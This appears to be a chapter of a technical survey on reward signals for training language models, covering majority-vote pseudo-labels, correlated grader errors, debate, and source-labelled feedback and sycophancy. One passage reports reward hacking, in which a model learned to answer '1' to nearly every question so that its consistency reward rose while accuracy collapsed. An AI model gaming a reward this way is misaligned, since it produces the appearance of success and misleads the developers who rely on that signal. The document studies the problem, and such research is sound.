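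Suppose the right answer to a question is 12 and the model answers it ten times. Early in training, two answers are 15, one is 12, and the other seven are wrong in seven different ways. The most common answer is 15, so both 15s earn a reward and everything else earns nothing. The seven scattered answers have received the correct reward, which makes seven correct rewards out of ten. As training continues, 15 becomes more common:

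| Answers of 15 | Answers of 12 | Other wrong answers | Correct rewards | Advantage of 15 | Advantage of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 of 10 | +2.00 | −0.50 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 of 10 | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 10 | 0 | – |

Training already favours 15 over 12 in the first row, where 70% of the rewards are correct. By the last row, every answer is wrong and earns a reward, so the advantages are all zero and training can't move the model away from 15.

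The 92% figure is less reassuring than it looks because it is an accuracy. J is more informative for a single question. When the majority answer is right, the source accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, so J is 1. When the majority answer is wrong, the source rejects every right answer and accepts some wrong ones, so J is negative (−0.22 in the first row of the table and −0.67 in the second).

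*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds to the damage. The paper proposes rewarding the leading answer only if it has a large enough share of the votes and a clear lead over the runner-up, so an answer with two votes out of ten would not qualify. This rule prevents weakly supported mistakes from spreading, but mistakes the model makes consistently would still pass.

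The majority answer is often wrong on hard questions. Gupta and Joshi report that it was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of AIME 2024 problems in the tests described in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Drawing more answers does little to change this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares 16, 32 and 64 answers per question and finds that larger numbers make training steadier, because the vote depends less on chance. But a larger sample only identifies the model's most likely answer more reliably, whether or not that answer is right.

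### Why the answers converge

He and colleagues worked out how quickly agreement can grow. Let $p$ be the share of the model's answers that match the majority. Suppose one round of training reached the optimum of the penalised objective from the first section, with the current model as its starting point. The new share $p'$ would then satisfy

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $\beta$ at 1, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by 2.72. An answer that starts with 20% of the votes would reach 40%, 65%, 83% and then 93%. A real training step moves the share in the same direction, but only part of the way. He et al. prove that the model ends up giving only its initial majority answer, whether or not that answer is right, provided that it keeps getting the most votes and each step raises its share.

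Training a model on its own majority answer can be called sharpening, because it concentrates the model on what it already prefers. It can be very useful. A model that gives the right answer 40% of the time and scatters the rest among many wrong ones can end up right nearly every time. Gupta and Joshi report that TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, although they warn that the model may have seen those problems before. In Yue and Vance's experiments, training a model on its own majority answer taught it when to abstain about as well as using an answer key did.

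Sharpening rarely corrects a model's preferred answer to the question it is training on. He et al. trained a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confident answers. The model's most likely answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model just became more certain.

The effect on other problems can be better than this suggests. He and colleagues also trained a model on 32 problems chosen because its majority answers were almost all wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers on those problems were right, yet accuracy on two separate competition tests had risen. They argue that the model also became more confident on the test problems, where its preferred answers were more often right. Other researchers they cite attribute early gains from such rewards to the model learning the expected answer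 format. Under either explanation, a rising test score is weak evidence that the rewards were correct.

### Collapse in longer training

Majority reward can look as good as an answer key at first. He and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-1.7B-Base with each reward on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On three competition benchmarks, the majority version initially matched or beat the answer-key version, but later its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. They varied the randomness of sampling, the batch size, the penalty for straying from the starting model and the number of answers per question, and the model eventually got worse under nearly every setting. Even with the most stable choices combined, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

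*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes one such collapse, in which another Qwen3-1.7B-Base model learned to answer "1" to almost every question. Because its answers then agreed, the reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, close to its maximum, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. About 2.4% of the questions had 1 as their correct answer, so the model was by then right only by coincidence. This is reward hacking, because the reward depended on consistency and the easiest way to be consistent was to give the same answer every time. The paper's remedy is to stop the reward from directly changing the tokens of the final answer, so that it acts only on the reasoning. Accuracy then stayed close to that of a run that used correct answers.

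Some models start with so few correct majority answers that they never improve. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports that almost all of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's majority answers were wrong from the start when it trained on AIME 2025 problems. Agreement among its answers still rose towards 100%, and accuracy on the validation problems fell to zero.

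The size of the training set also matters. In He and colleagues' experiments, models trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. Training directly on a 40-problem test was also stable, probably because a model can settle its answers to a few dozen problems without changing much else. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32. Majority reward is therefore more reasonable for adapting a model to a small set of questions than for general training, although the model may still become certain of some wrong answers.

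How long a model can train on majority reward before collapsing varies widely. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200, while a version of the Qwen model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from later training with correct answers. He and colleagues therefore suggest choosing a base model with a short majority-reward run, which in their comparison used less than a fifth as many tokens as full training. A developer would still need some known answers, because they define collapse by comparing the rewards with the correct ones, although they say the test needs no answer key.

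Rewarding a model's confidence instead of using a vote has the same problem. When He and colleagues rewarded a model for the total probability of its answer, the answers became very short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token made the model repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. The methods that kept working longest were rewarding the majority answer and rewarding self-certainty, which compares the model's predictions with a uniform guess.

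### Losses that the average conceals

Average accuracy can hold steady while a model loses the ability to solve particular problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems while three models trained with majority reward. Across the models, performance worsened on 21.6% of problems, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. The models could already solve another 44.5%, and mainly became more consistent on them.

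The losses were concentrated in the weakest model:

| Problems in MATH-500 | Got worse | Newly solved | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9% → 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2% → 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9% → 89.1% |

The figures for Llama are hard to reconcile. Lin and colleagues report that the problems that got worse lost an average of 63 percentage points, while most of the others barely changed. If 53.8% of the problems lost that much, average accuracy should have fallen by about 34 points instead of rising by 8. The accuracy figure may come from an earlier point in training than the counts, or from a different way of sampling answers. Elsewhere, the paper gives the share of problems that got worse as 60.2%. The paper is good evidence that wrong majorities displaced right answers, but not of how often this happens without affecting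 average accuracy.

The loss seems to happen early. On the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up getting wrong, the right answer won the vote about 58% of the time at first and almost never in the last third of training. Lin and colleagues found that the majority answers changed often early in training and then settled. Llama's answers were right 41.1% of the time before the majority answers settled and 3.3% of the time afterward.

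Their method uses this pattern to adjust training. It reduces the reward while a problem's majority answer is unstable, gives a small reward to well-supported minority answers, and skips some updates on problems where one answer has become dominant after competing with others. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B.

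A developer can count how often a model's majority answers change without knowing the correct ones. The count shows when the model is settling on an answer, but not whether that answer is right. Checking that requires information from outside the model. Gupta and Joshi report that, in one study, correct labels for a well-chosen fifth of the problems were enough to prevent collapse.

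## Adding peer models: panels, cross-review and debate

A second model can catch mistakes that a model misses in its own work, but only if the two models make different mistakes. If both believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, asking the second one adds nothing. Developers use peers in three main ways:

- In a panel, several models judge the same output separately, and a program counts their votes.
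- In cross-review, one model looks for faults in another model's work.
- In debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, usually for a few rounds before a final vote.

Models in a panel share only the errors they already had in common, but in a debate they can also pass errors to each other.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Suppose $n$ graders have similar error rates, and let $\rho$ be the average correlation between their errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same outputs. The average of their votes has a variance of $(1 + (n-1)\rho)/n$ times that of a single vote, so the panel is as steady as

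$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. The formula comes from survey sampling, where people from the same village or household tend to give similar answers. For nine graders with a correlation of 0.44, it gives

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.44} = \frac{9}{4.52} \approx 2.$$

Adding graders hardly helps, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$, which here is about 2.3.

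Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven developers, used as graders on four tasks with 1,000 items each. Three tasks tested inference, such as whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each item was the majority choice of 100 people. The fourth task, from the RewardBench benchmark, was to pick the better of two answers. Kohli recorded each grader's wrong answers as 1 and right answers as 0, calculated the correlation between these records for each of the 36 pairs of graders, and put the average correlation into the formula.

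| Task | Error correlation | Effective votes | Best single grader | Panel | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 0.391 | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (inference) | 0.354 | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (inference) | 0.328 | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (preference) | 0.440 | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The panel never clearly beat its best member. That comparison slightly understates the panel's value, because a developer needs trusted judgments to find out which member is best. On MNLI the nine graders averaged 67.5%, so the panel did 4.5 points better than a developer could expect from picking one at random.

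Kohli tried several ways to improve the panel. Rewording the prompt changed almost nothing, and asking the graders to reason first raised the correlation to 0.456. Using only the best grader from each developer reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. Weighting graders by their accuracy, or estimating their error rates from the votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent graders.

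Some of the shared "errors" on the inference tasks may be defensible readings, because people also disagreed about many items. But on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine graders still provided only 2.67 effective votes.

Unanimity among graders is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. All nine graders gave the same label to 319 MNLI items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. When at least one grader disagreed, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time, so disagreement is a useful warning. Gupta and Joshi likewise report that most outputs that model-based checkers disagreed on were incorrect.

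### The errors that voting leaves behind

The number of effective votes doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote. Suppose one output in ten contains a trap that fools every grader, and on the rest each grader errs independently one time in nine. Each grader is then right 80% of the time, and the correlation between any two graders' errors is 0.44.

| Graders | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, with the trap |
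|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% |
| 9 | 98% | 90% |

The nine graders have about two effective votes, but their majority is right as often as that of three independent graders. Adding graders can never raise the majority's accuracy above 90%, because voting removes only the errors outside the trap.

Correlated errors matter more in training than in evaluation. A panel can often outvote an error that only one grader makes, but a false positive that all the graders share still earns a full reward. If the model being trained can exploit that error, far more than one output in ten will trigger it. Shared rejections also survive a vote. Yue and Vance's panel of five graders, for example, kept its blind spot about former states. It's therefore worth calculating the correlation between graders separately for wrong and right outputs. This need not require a large sample, since Kohli's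 estimates stabilized after about 200 items.

### Evidence that models err alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors, covering more than 350 models. It measures how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

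Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions themselves. A wrong option can be especially plausible, and if the answer key is mistaken, two models that both give the correct answer count as making the same error. But the questions don't as easily explain why models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, or why more accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies.

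Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key to grade the other models. Such a judge accepts wrong answers that match its own and rejects right answers to questions it got wrong. As a result, it overrated most models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated stronger ones. In training, a model that became better than such a judge would lose reward for the answers it had improved.

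A grader can also favour similar models when it marks free-text answers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine graders mark 39 models' answers to hard questions without reference answers. They measured similarity with a version of Cohen's kappa that compares the probabilities two models give to each answer option and corrects for the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy.

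Every grader gave higher marks to models that resembled it. After controlling for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. Excluding a model from grading its own work therefore doesn't remove the bias toward similar models.

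Goel and colleagues found that differences between models can also help in training. They trained stronger models on labels written by weaker ones, and across 12 pairs of models, the stronger models gained more on tasks where the two were less alike. This suggests that how much a model learns from a peer depends on what the peer gets right that the learner gets wrong, as well as on the peer's overall accuracy.

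Polling several models can be less accurate than choosing one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weak evidence for the paper's interpretation that the models collectively know the answers, because 15 random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

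### One model reviewing another's work

A peer model has to do more in cross-review than in a vote, because it must find each fault and say where it is. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested cross-review by extending the earlier experiment on fresh-session reviews. Song used the same 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 inserted errors in total, and added reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

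In the main comparison, every reviewer saw only the finished work. One fresh-session review by Opus found 56 errors, and a second Opus review raised the total to 64 (42.7%). When GPT-5.4 did the second review instead, the total was 85 (56.7%). The 95% interval for the 14-point difference is 6.7 to 22.0 points.

The two models still missed many of the same errors. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors by itself, 35 of which Opus had also found. Together they found 85, but they would have found about 96 if their successes had been independent. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total to only 87.

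The result doesn't show that the difference between the models helped, because GPT-5.4 may simply be a better reviewer. On the 29 pieces of work for which Song had complete records, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, but the interval for that gap includes zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also differs from Opus, was no better than Opus at reviewing the work.

The evidence is weak in other ways too. Song worked alone and reused the Opus reviews from the earlier experiment, whose records can't be verified. The program that matched findings to inserted errors could credit a finding with the right line number even if it described something else. It also searched for Korean keywords, although 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in the main comparison were in English, so it may have missed some correct findings. Reviews by the same model varied a lot, with three rounds by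 Opus finding 56, 37 and 29 errors. When Song repeated the comparison on another benchmark's existing data, a mixed pair found 0.5 percentage points more than two reviews by the same model, a difference that could be due to chance.

Even if the gain is real, a second reviewer adds false alarms. As with Opus, over two thirds of GPT-5.4's findings matched no inserted error. Some false alarms were specific to cross-review, such as flagging an unfamiliar feature as nonexistent. As in self-revision, false alarms can outweigh the benefit of finding more errors.

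The best reviewer may depend on the material. All six cross-review set-ups did better than all four same-model ones on tutorials, while Opus did best on its own code. Song did not test these differences for statistical significance, so they give a reason to try both kinds of review but don't establish a rule.

### Debate compared with a simple vote

Debate lets models correct each other before they vote. Asking several times usually improves accuracy by itself, so researchers have to compare the final vote with a vote on the first answers to find out whether the discussion helps.

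Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made this comparison with five copies of a model on seven benchmarks. The debate figures below come from the version in which every copy reads all the others' answers.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote on five first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after 2 rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
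| Vote after 5 rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Their explanation starts with a model that treats its peers' answers as evidence. Suppose its belief in the right answer is $p$, with a weight equal to $A$ earlier observations. It then reads $m$ answers, each of which is right with the same probability $p$, and counts them as new observations. Its expected belief afterwards is

$$\frac{pA + pm}{A + m} = p.$$

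Debate among copies of a model can raise or lower support for the right answer on any one question, but on average it does neither. Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of individual copies stayed roughly flat from round to round.

Debate can make a majority vote less accurate even if each model stays as accurate as before, because voting helps only when the models make different mistakes. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and five models are each right 60% of the time, independently. Their majority is right 68% of the time. If they first discuss the question until they all agree, and each is still right 60% of the time, the vote is right only 60% of the time.

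The derivation counts answers and ignores the arguments that come with them, so it can't show that a good argument never helps. The results are also more mixed than the averages suggest. Most of Qwen's loss came from arithmetic and school mathematics. In arithmetic, the vote on first answers scored 99%, and the vote after two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other five benchmarks, Qwen scored about a point higher after two rounds of debate than with the vote on first answers, although Llama still did better with the vote on first answers.

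This helps reconcile the study with a more recent one, *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026), which found small gains but left numerical questions out of its accuracy comparison. In that study, three copies of a model debated for three rounds. To separate the effect of peers from the effect of extra thinking, the same copies also reconsidered their own answers for three rounds without seeing each other's.

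| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, debate minus vote on first answers | +1.2 points | +0.5 (not clearly above zero) | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous wrong answers, debate minus reconsidering alone | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |

A developer who treats unanimity as a sign of reliability would therefore be misled more often after a debate. In a longer test on questions where the copies had first disagreed, three debating copies counted as 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when each worked alone. When a debate began with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement, the copies settled on the majority's original answer 73 to 83% of the time, depending on the model.

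Batra and colleagues also tested when the copies changed their answers, by making each one answer after it had read the others' messages but before it wrote any reasoning of its own. In 65% of the cases where Qwen changed its answer during debate, it already gave the new answer at that point, compared with 22% when it was reconsidering alone. The explanation it then wrote often justified a change it had already made. Still, the other copies' reasoning influenced Qwen more than their answers alone did, so a convincing but faulty argument can lead a copy to a wrong answer.

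### When discussion lowers accuracy, and when it might help

The risk also applies to models used as graders. In *SLMJury* (2026), Qwen3-4B judged answers with 87.8% accuracy alone and 87.0% after three copies had debated. When the copies disagreed at first, the one with the right verdict gave it up in 35 to 40% of cases. The best group of different models reached only 84.5%, apparently because weaker members persuaded the stronger one to abandon correct verdicts. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) reports that accuracy fell during debates even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones.

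One of the largest effects was again in mathematics. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that copies of Ministral, a small model from Mistral, abandoned a right answer 70% of the time after reading their peers' working on GSM-Hard, a set of school maths problems with awkward numbers. Letting each copy correct itself in isolation gave better results than unguided debate. In some runs the group's vote got worse even though the copies were more likely to fix a wrong answer than to drop a right one. Part of the reason may be that, as in self-revision, there are often more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix.

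The case for debate is reasonable when at least one model in the group has the right answer. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) separates answer changes caused by peers from those a model would have made on reconsidering alone. It found that helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones when at least one peer was right. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that models starting in a correct majority almost always kept their answer, so the success of a debate depended on whether models could overturn a wrong majority. Voting cannot overturn a wrong majority, so this is the one task where debate has a clear advantage in principle.

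To estimate how much debate could improve, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to freeze any copy that gave a right answer, so that debate could no longer change it. Qwen's average rose to between 82 and 84%. Developers don't have an answer key in real use, so they also tried freezing copies that agreed with the current majority. That brought debate back up to 76%, slightly below the 76.9% from voting on the first answers. The right answer often appeared somewhere in the discussion, but the models had no reliable way to recognise it.

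A developer who tries debate can save the models' first answers at no extra cost and, on questions with an answer key, check whether the final vote is more accurate than a majority vote of those first answers. If it isn't, the money is probably better spent on a checker, a reference answer or a grader with different weaknesses.

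## Telling a model who the feedback comes from

Feedback often comes from sources of very different quality, so it seems natural to label it with its source. Whether the label can help depends on how the feedback reaches the model. In a prompt, the model can use the label to decide how much to rely on the feedback. In weight training, the label matters only if it is part of the text the model trains on, because, as Borges and colleagues pointed out, a model can identify a source only if the text names it.

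### How much a source's disagreement should count

Suppose a model is 70% sure that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. An expert who is right 90% of the time answers no. By Bayes' rule, the probability of yes is now

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.07}{0.34} \approx 0.21.$$

The model should switch to no and be 79% sure of it. If the disagreement comes from a peer who is right 60% of the time, the probability of yes is

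$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.28}{0.46} \approx 0.61,$$

so the model should keep its answer but be less sure of it.

On a yes-or-no question, one source's disagreement should change the model's answer only if the source's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence. A model that is 95% sure should therefore keep its answer even if the expert disagrees, although its confidence should fall to 68%. If three peers all say no, the model that was 70% sure should change its answer, provided the peers' errors are independent, which is rarely true of language models. The calculation also assumes that the source is equally accurate whether the correct answer is yes or no, that its errors don't depend on the model's, and that the model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence.

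Tests on real models support the idea that how much a model should defer to advice depends on the model itself. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the more competent a model is, the more reliable a source must be for its advice to help. For all nine models tested, the best rule for when to defer depended on more than the source.

### The same answer under different names

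Researchers isolate the effect of the named source by keeping the suggested answer the same and changing only who is said to have given it. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions and told them that up to nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. That answer was right half the time for each type of source.

On reading-comprehension questions, the models gave the wrong answer 36.5% of the time when nine experts had given it, and 16.0% of the time when nine other language models had. They were wrong 10 to 12% of the time with no suggestion, so the other models' opinion had little effect. Nine friends had about as much influence as nine models. When a single expert and a single language model disagreed, the models changed their answers on only 7% of the reading questions, but 91% of those changes were towards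 the expert. When a friend replaced the expert, only 40% of the changes were towards the friend.

Giving experts more weight is not a mistake in itself. These experts were no more accurate than a coin toss, but the model could not have known that from the prompt.

Models also respond to finer differences in rank. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) added one line to exam questions saying that a person of a given rank thought a particular answer was right. The table shows the effect on an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 54.3% on medical questions without the line.

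| Who endorses the answer | Change if the answer is right | Change if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

The model's accuracy was 92.4% when the physician endorsed a right answer and 18.7% when the physician endorsed a wrong one. If right and wrong endorsements were spread evenly across the questions, a physician would need to be right only 48% of the time for the model to gain from listening. For a model this weak, deferring to the physician can be reasonable even though a wrong endorsement lowers its accuracy by 35.6 points.

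The fall after a student's correct endorsement is odd, and it suggests that the extra line did more than convey an opinion. So does Qwen2.5-14B's result on the same test, where it scored 18.1 points higher when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer. Comparing physicians with students is therefore safer than comparing either with no endorsement. Mammen and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as others, but they read each model's choice directly from the probabilities of the answer letters, so the reasoning models could not reason before answering.

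### Users, sources and self-described experts

A user who claims expertise in the first person influences a model's answers much less than a cited authority does. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' wrong opinions 63.7% of the time on average, and describing the user as a beginner or as advanced changed the rate by no more than 4.4% in any model.

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, compared the two directly on trivia questions. One note attributed a wrong answer to "the verified source". In the other, a user claimed to be a domain expert and to be "pretty sure" of the same answer. The table shows five of the eight models:

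| Model | Right answers dropped for the verified source | Rise in wrong answers, verified source | Rise in wrong answers, expert user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% | 79.6 points | 0.8 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% | 79.3 | 20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% | 78.1 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% | −0.1 | −1.4 |

The other three models, Qwen3.5 and two from the OLMo family, responded more similarly to the two notes. "Verified" also sounds more certain than "pretty sure", so part of the gap could come from the wording. But Kumar and Chopra also tested three open models using identical wording for the claim and changing only the description of the speaker, and a gap of 20 to 50 points remained.

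This kind of deference can do more harm to a strong model. GPT-5.4 got 7.9% of the questions wrong without a note and 49.4% wrong when the source endorsed a wrong answer. Even if correct notes had fixed every mistake, the source would need to be right 84% of the time to keep the error rate from rising.

Such figures may not be comparable across studies. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) replayed the same answers from eleven frontier models with different kinds of pushback, and concluded that the share of answers a model changes cannot be interpreted apart from the test's settings.

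### Why less sycophancy can mean less learning

Early tests of sycophancy counted how often a model changed its answer under pressure. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes one in which asking only "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers across ten models. But a low rate of changed answers can also mean that a model resists correction. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore separates two rates. Unsupported yielding, which should be low, is the share of right answers that the model drops when a user objects without offering new information. Rational updating, which should be high, is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when it receives relevant evidence.

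*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found that sycophancy and in-context updating tend to rise and fall together. The study measured how often models adopted a suggested answer that contradicted their own. In half the cases, the suggestion was right and the model was wrong.

| Model | Adopts a user's suggestion | Adopts a trustworthy source's suggestion |
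|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus is the better model on the first column alone, but it ignored nearly three quarters of the suggestions from experts, textbooks and tools, which it had good reason to take seriously. Telling models not to defer to the user also made them less responsive to reliable sources, which the instructions didn't mention.

Researchers often explain sycophancy, the fault that made OpenAI withdraw its GPT-4o update, as an attempt to win the user's approval. Shapira and colleagues tested this by telling models that either the user or only a private grader would see the answer. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases, so the models seem to treat it as evidence and give it too much weight. In a separate experiment, models became more likely to adopt a source's answer as its stated accuracy rose from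 20% to 90%. Bayes' rule requires a shift in that direction, but models may shift by the wrong amount. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) compared models' changes of confidence with those of an ideal Bayesian and found that they were too large in some cases and too small in others.

Studies disagree somewhat about whether deference to users and deference to sources have the same cause inside the model. Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 weights to zero in each of two small models, choosing weights that supported agreement with mistaken users. The models then also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources. In three open models, Kumar and Chopra instead removed the pattern of internal activity linked to a source's endorsement. Deference to sources fell by 64 to 78 points, while deference to users fell much less or rose.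 The results are compatible if the mechanisms overlap only partly. When Shapira and colleagues repeated their search using only reliable sources, they found about a third of the same weights, compared with 70 to 85% when they repeated the original search. A developer who trains a model to resist users should therefore test separately whether it still resists misleading sources and still accepts good corrections.

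### Correct feedback that models fail to use

Feedback from even a nearly perfect source can't help if the model fails to act on it. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini the correct answer to each problem, and the full solution where one existed. GPT-4.1 mini then wrote feedback on another model's mistakes without revealing the answer, and that model had up to ten attempts at each problem.

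Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four attempts and then levelled off. Even the best models ended below the accuracy they could have reached by using all the sound feedback, by 15 to 25% on competition mathematics and 3 to 8% on GPQA's science questions. Llama-4-Maverick reached 96.5% on GPQA with detailed feedback and 85.9% when told only that its answer was wrong. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that tried each one in turn would have reached 100% by the fourth attempt, but models often kept returning to one or two choices.

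Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the problems that Claude 3.7 never solved. Depending on the test and on whether Claude used extended thinking, o4-mini attributed 63 to 100% of them to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of a sample of its classifications. The failures had no clear link to the model's initial confidence, the familiarity of the subject or the number of reasoning steps, and different models got stuck on different questions. Making a model generate 25 answers and discard any it had already tried helped, but did not eliminate the failures.

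The researchers call this resistance to feedback, but some of it may be a lack of ability. No model got more than 20% right when asked to multiply five-digit numbers by the rules of base 16, and a model that can't carry out a correction will fail even if it accepts it. The experiment never changed the name attached to the feedback, so it doesn't show whether a more authoritative name would have helped.

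Feedback is still worth giving. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model fixed 89% of the problems in a set of naturalistic conversations with the user's feedback and 70% without it. Feedback helped a small model more, raising its rate from 26% to 53%, but that model still failed to fix nearly half the problems.

### Source tags in weight training

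A label in the training text can affect how much a model learns from that text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed this with invented names for famous people and two tags, each a random string of six characters. They trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages:

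1. The model trained on definitions, such as a tag followed by "xyz Cleopatra", and on separate questions and answers about xyz. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers. Those with the unreliable tag never did: one might define abc as Socrates, while the answers about abc described somebody else.
2. The model trained on definitions of new names, some with each tag. This time all the definitions were correct, and there were no questions or answers to show it.

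When the researchers then asked about the new names, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. It had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference was in how much it used them to answer questions. The second stage did not reward the model for treating them differently.

One possible explanation concerns the direction of the updates. A small training step of size $\eta$ on a definition $D$ changes the loss on a question $Q$ by roughly

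$$\Delta L_Q \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_D \cdot \nabla L_Q.$$

Learning the definition helps more with the question when the two gradients are more closely aligned. After the first stage, the gradients were more closely aligned for definitions with the reliable tag. Larger batches weakened the effect, as this explanation predicts, but they also made the model worse at everything, so the evidence is not conclusive.

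The tag's influence depended on how well it matched reliability. When half the definitions with each tag were correct, the model ignored the tags. When the tags matched reliability 95% of the time, the model relied on them too much. It absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though the training answers contradicted the false definitions.

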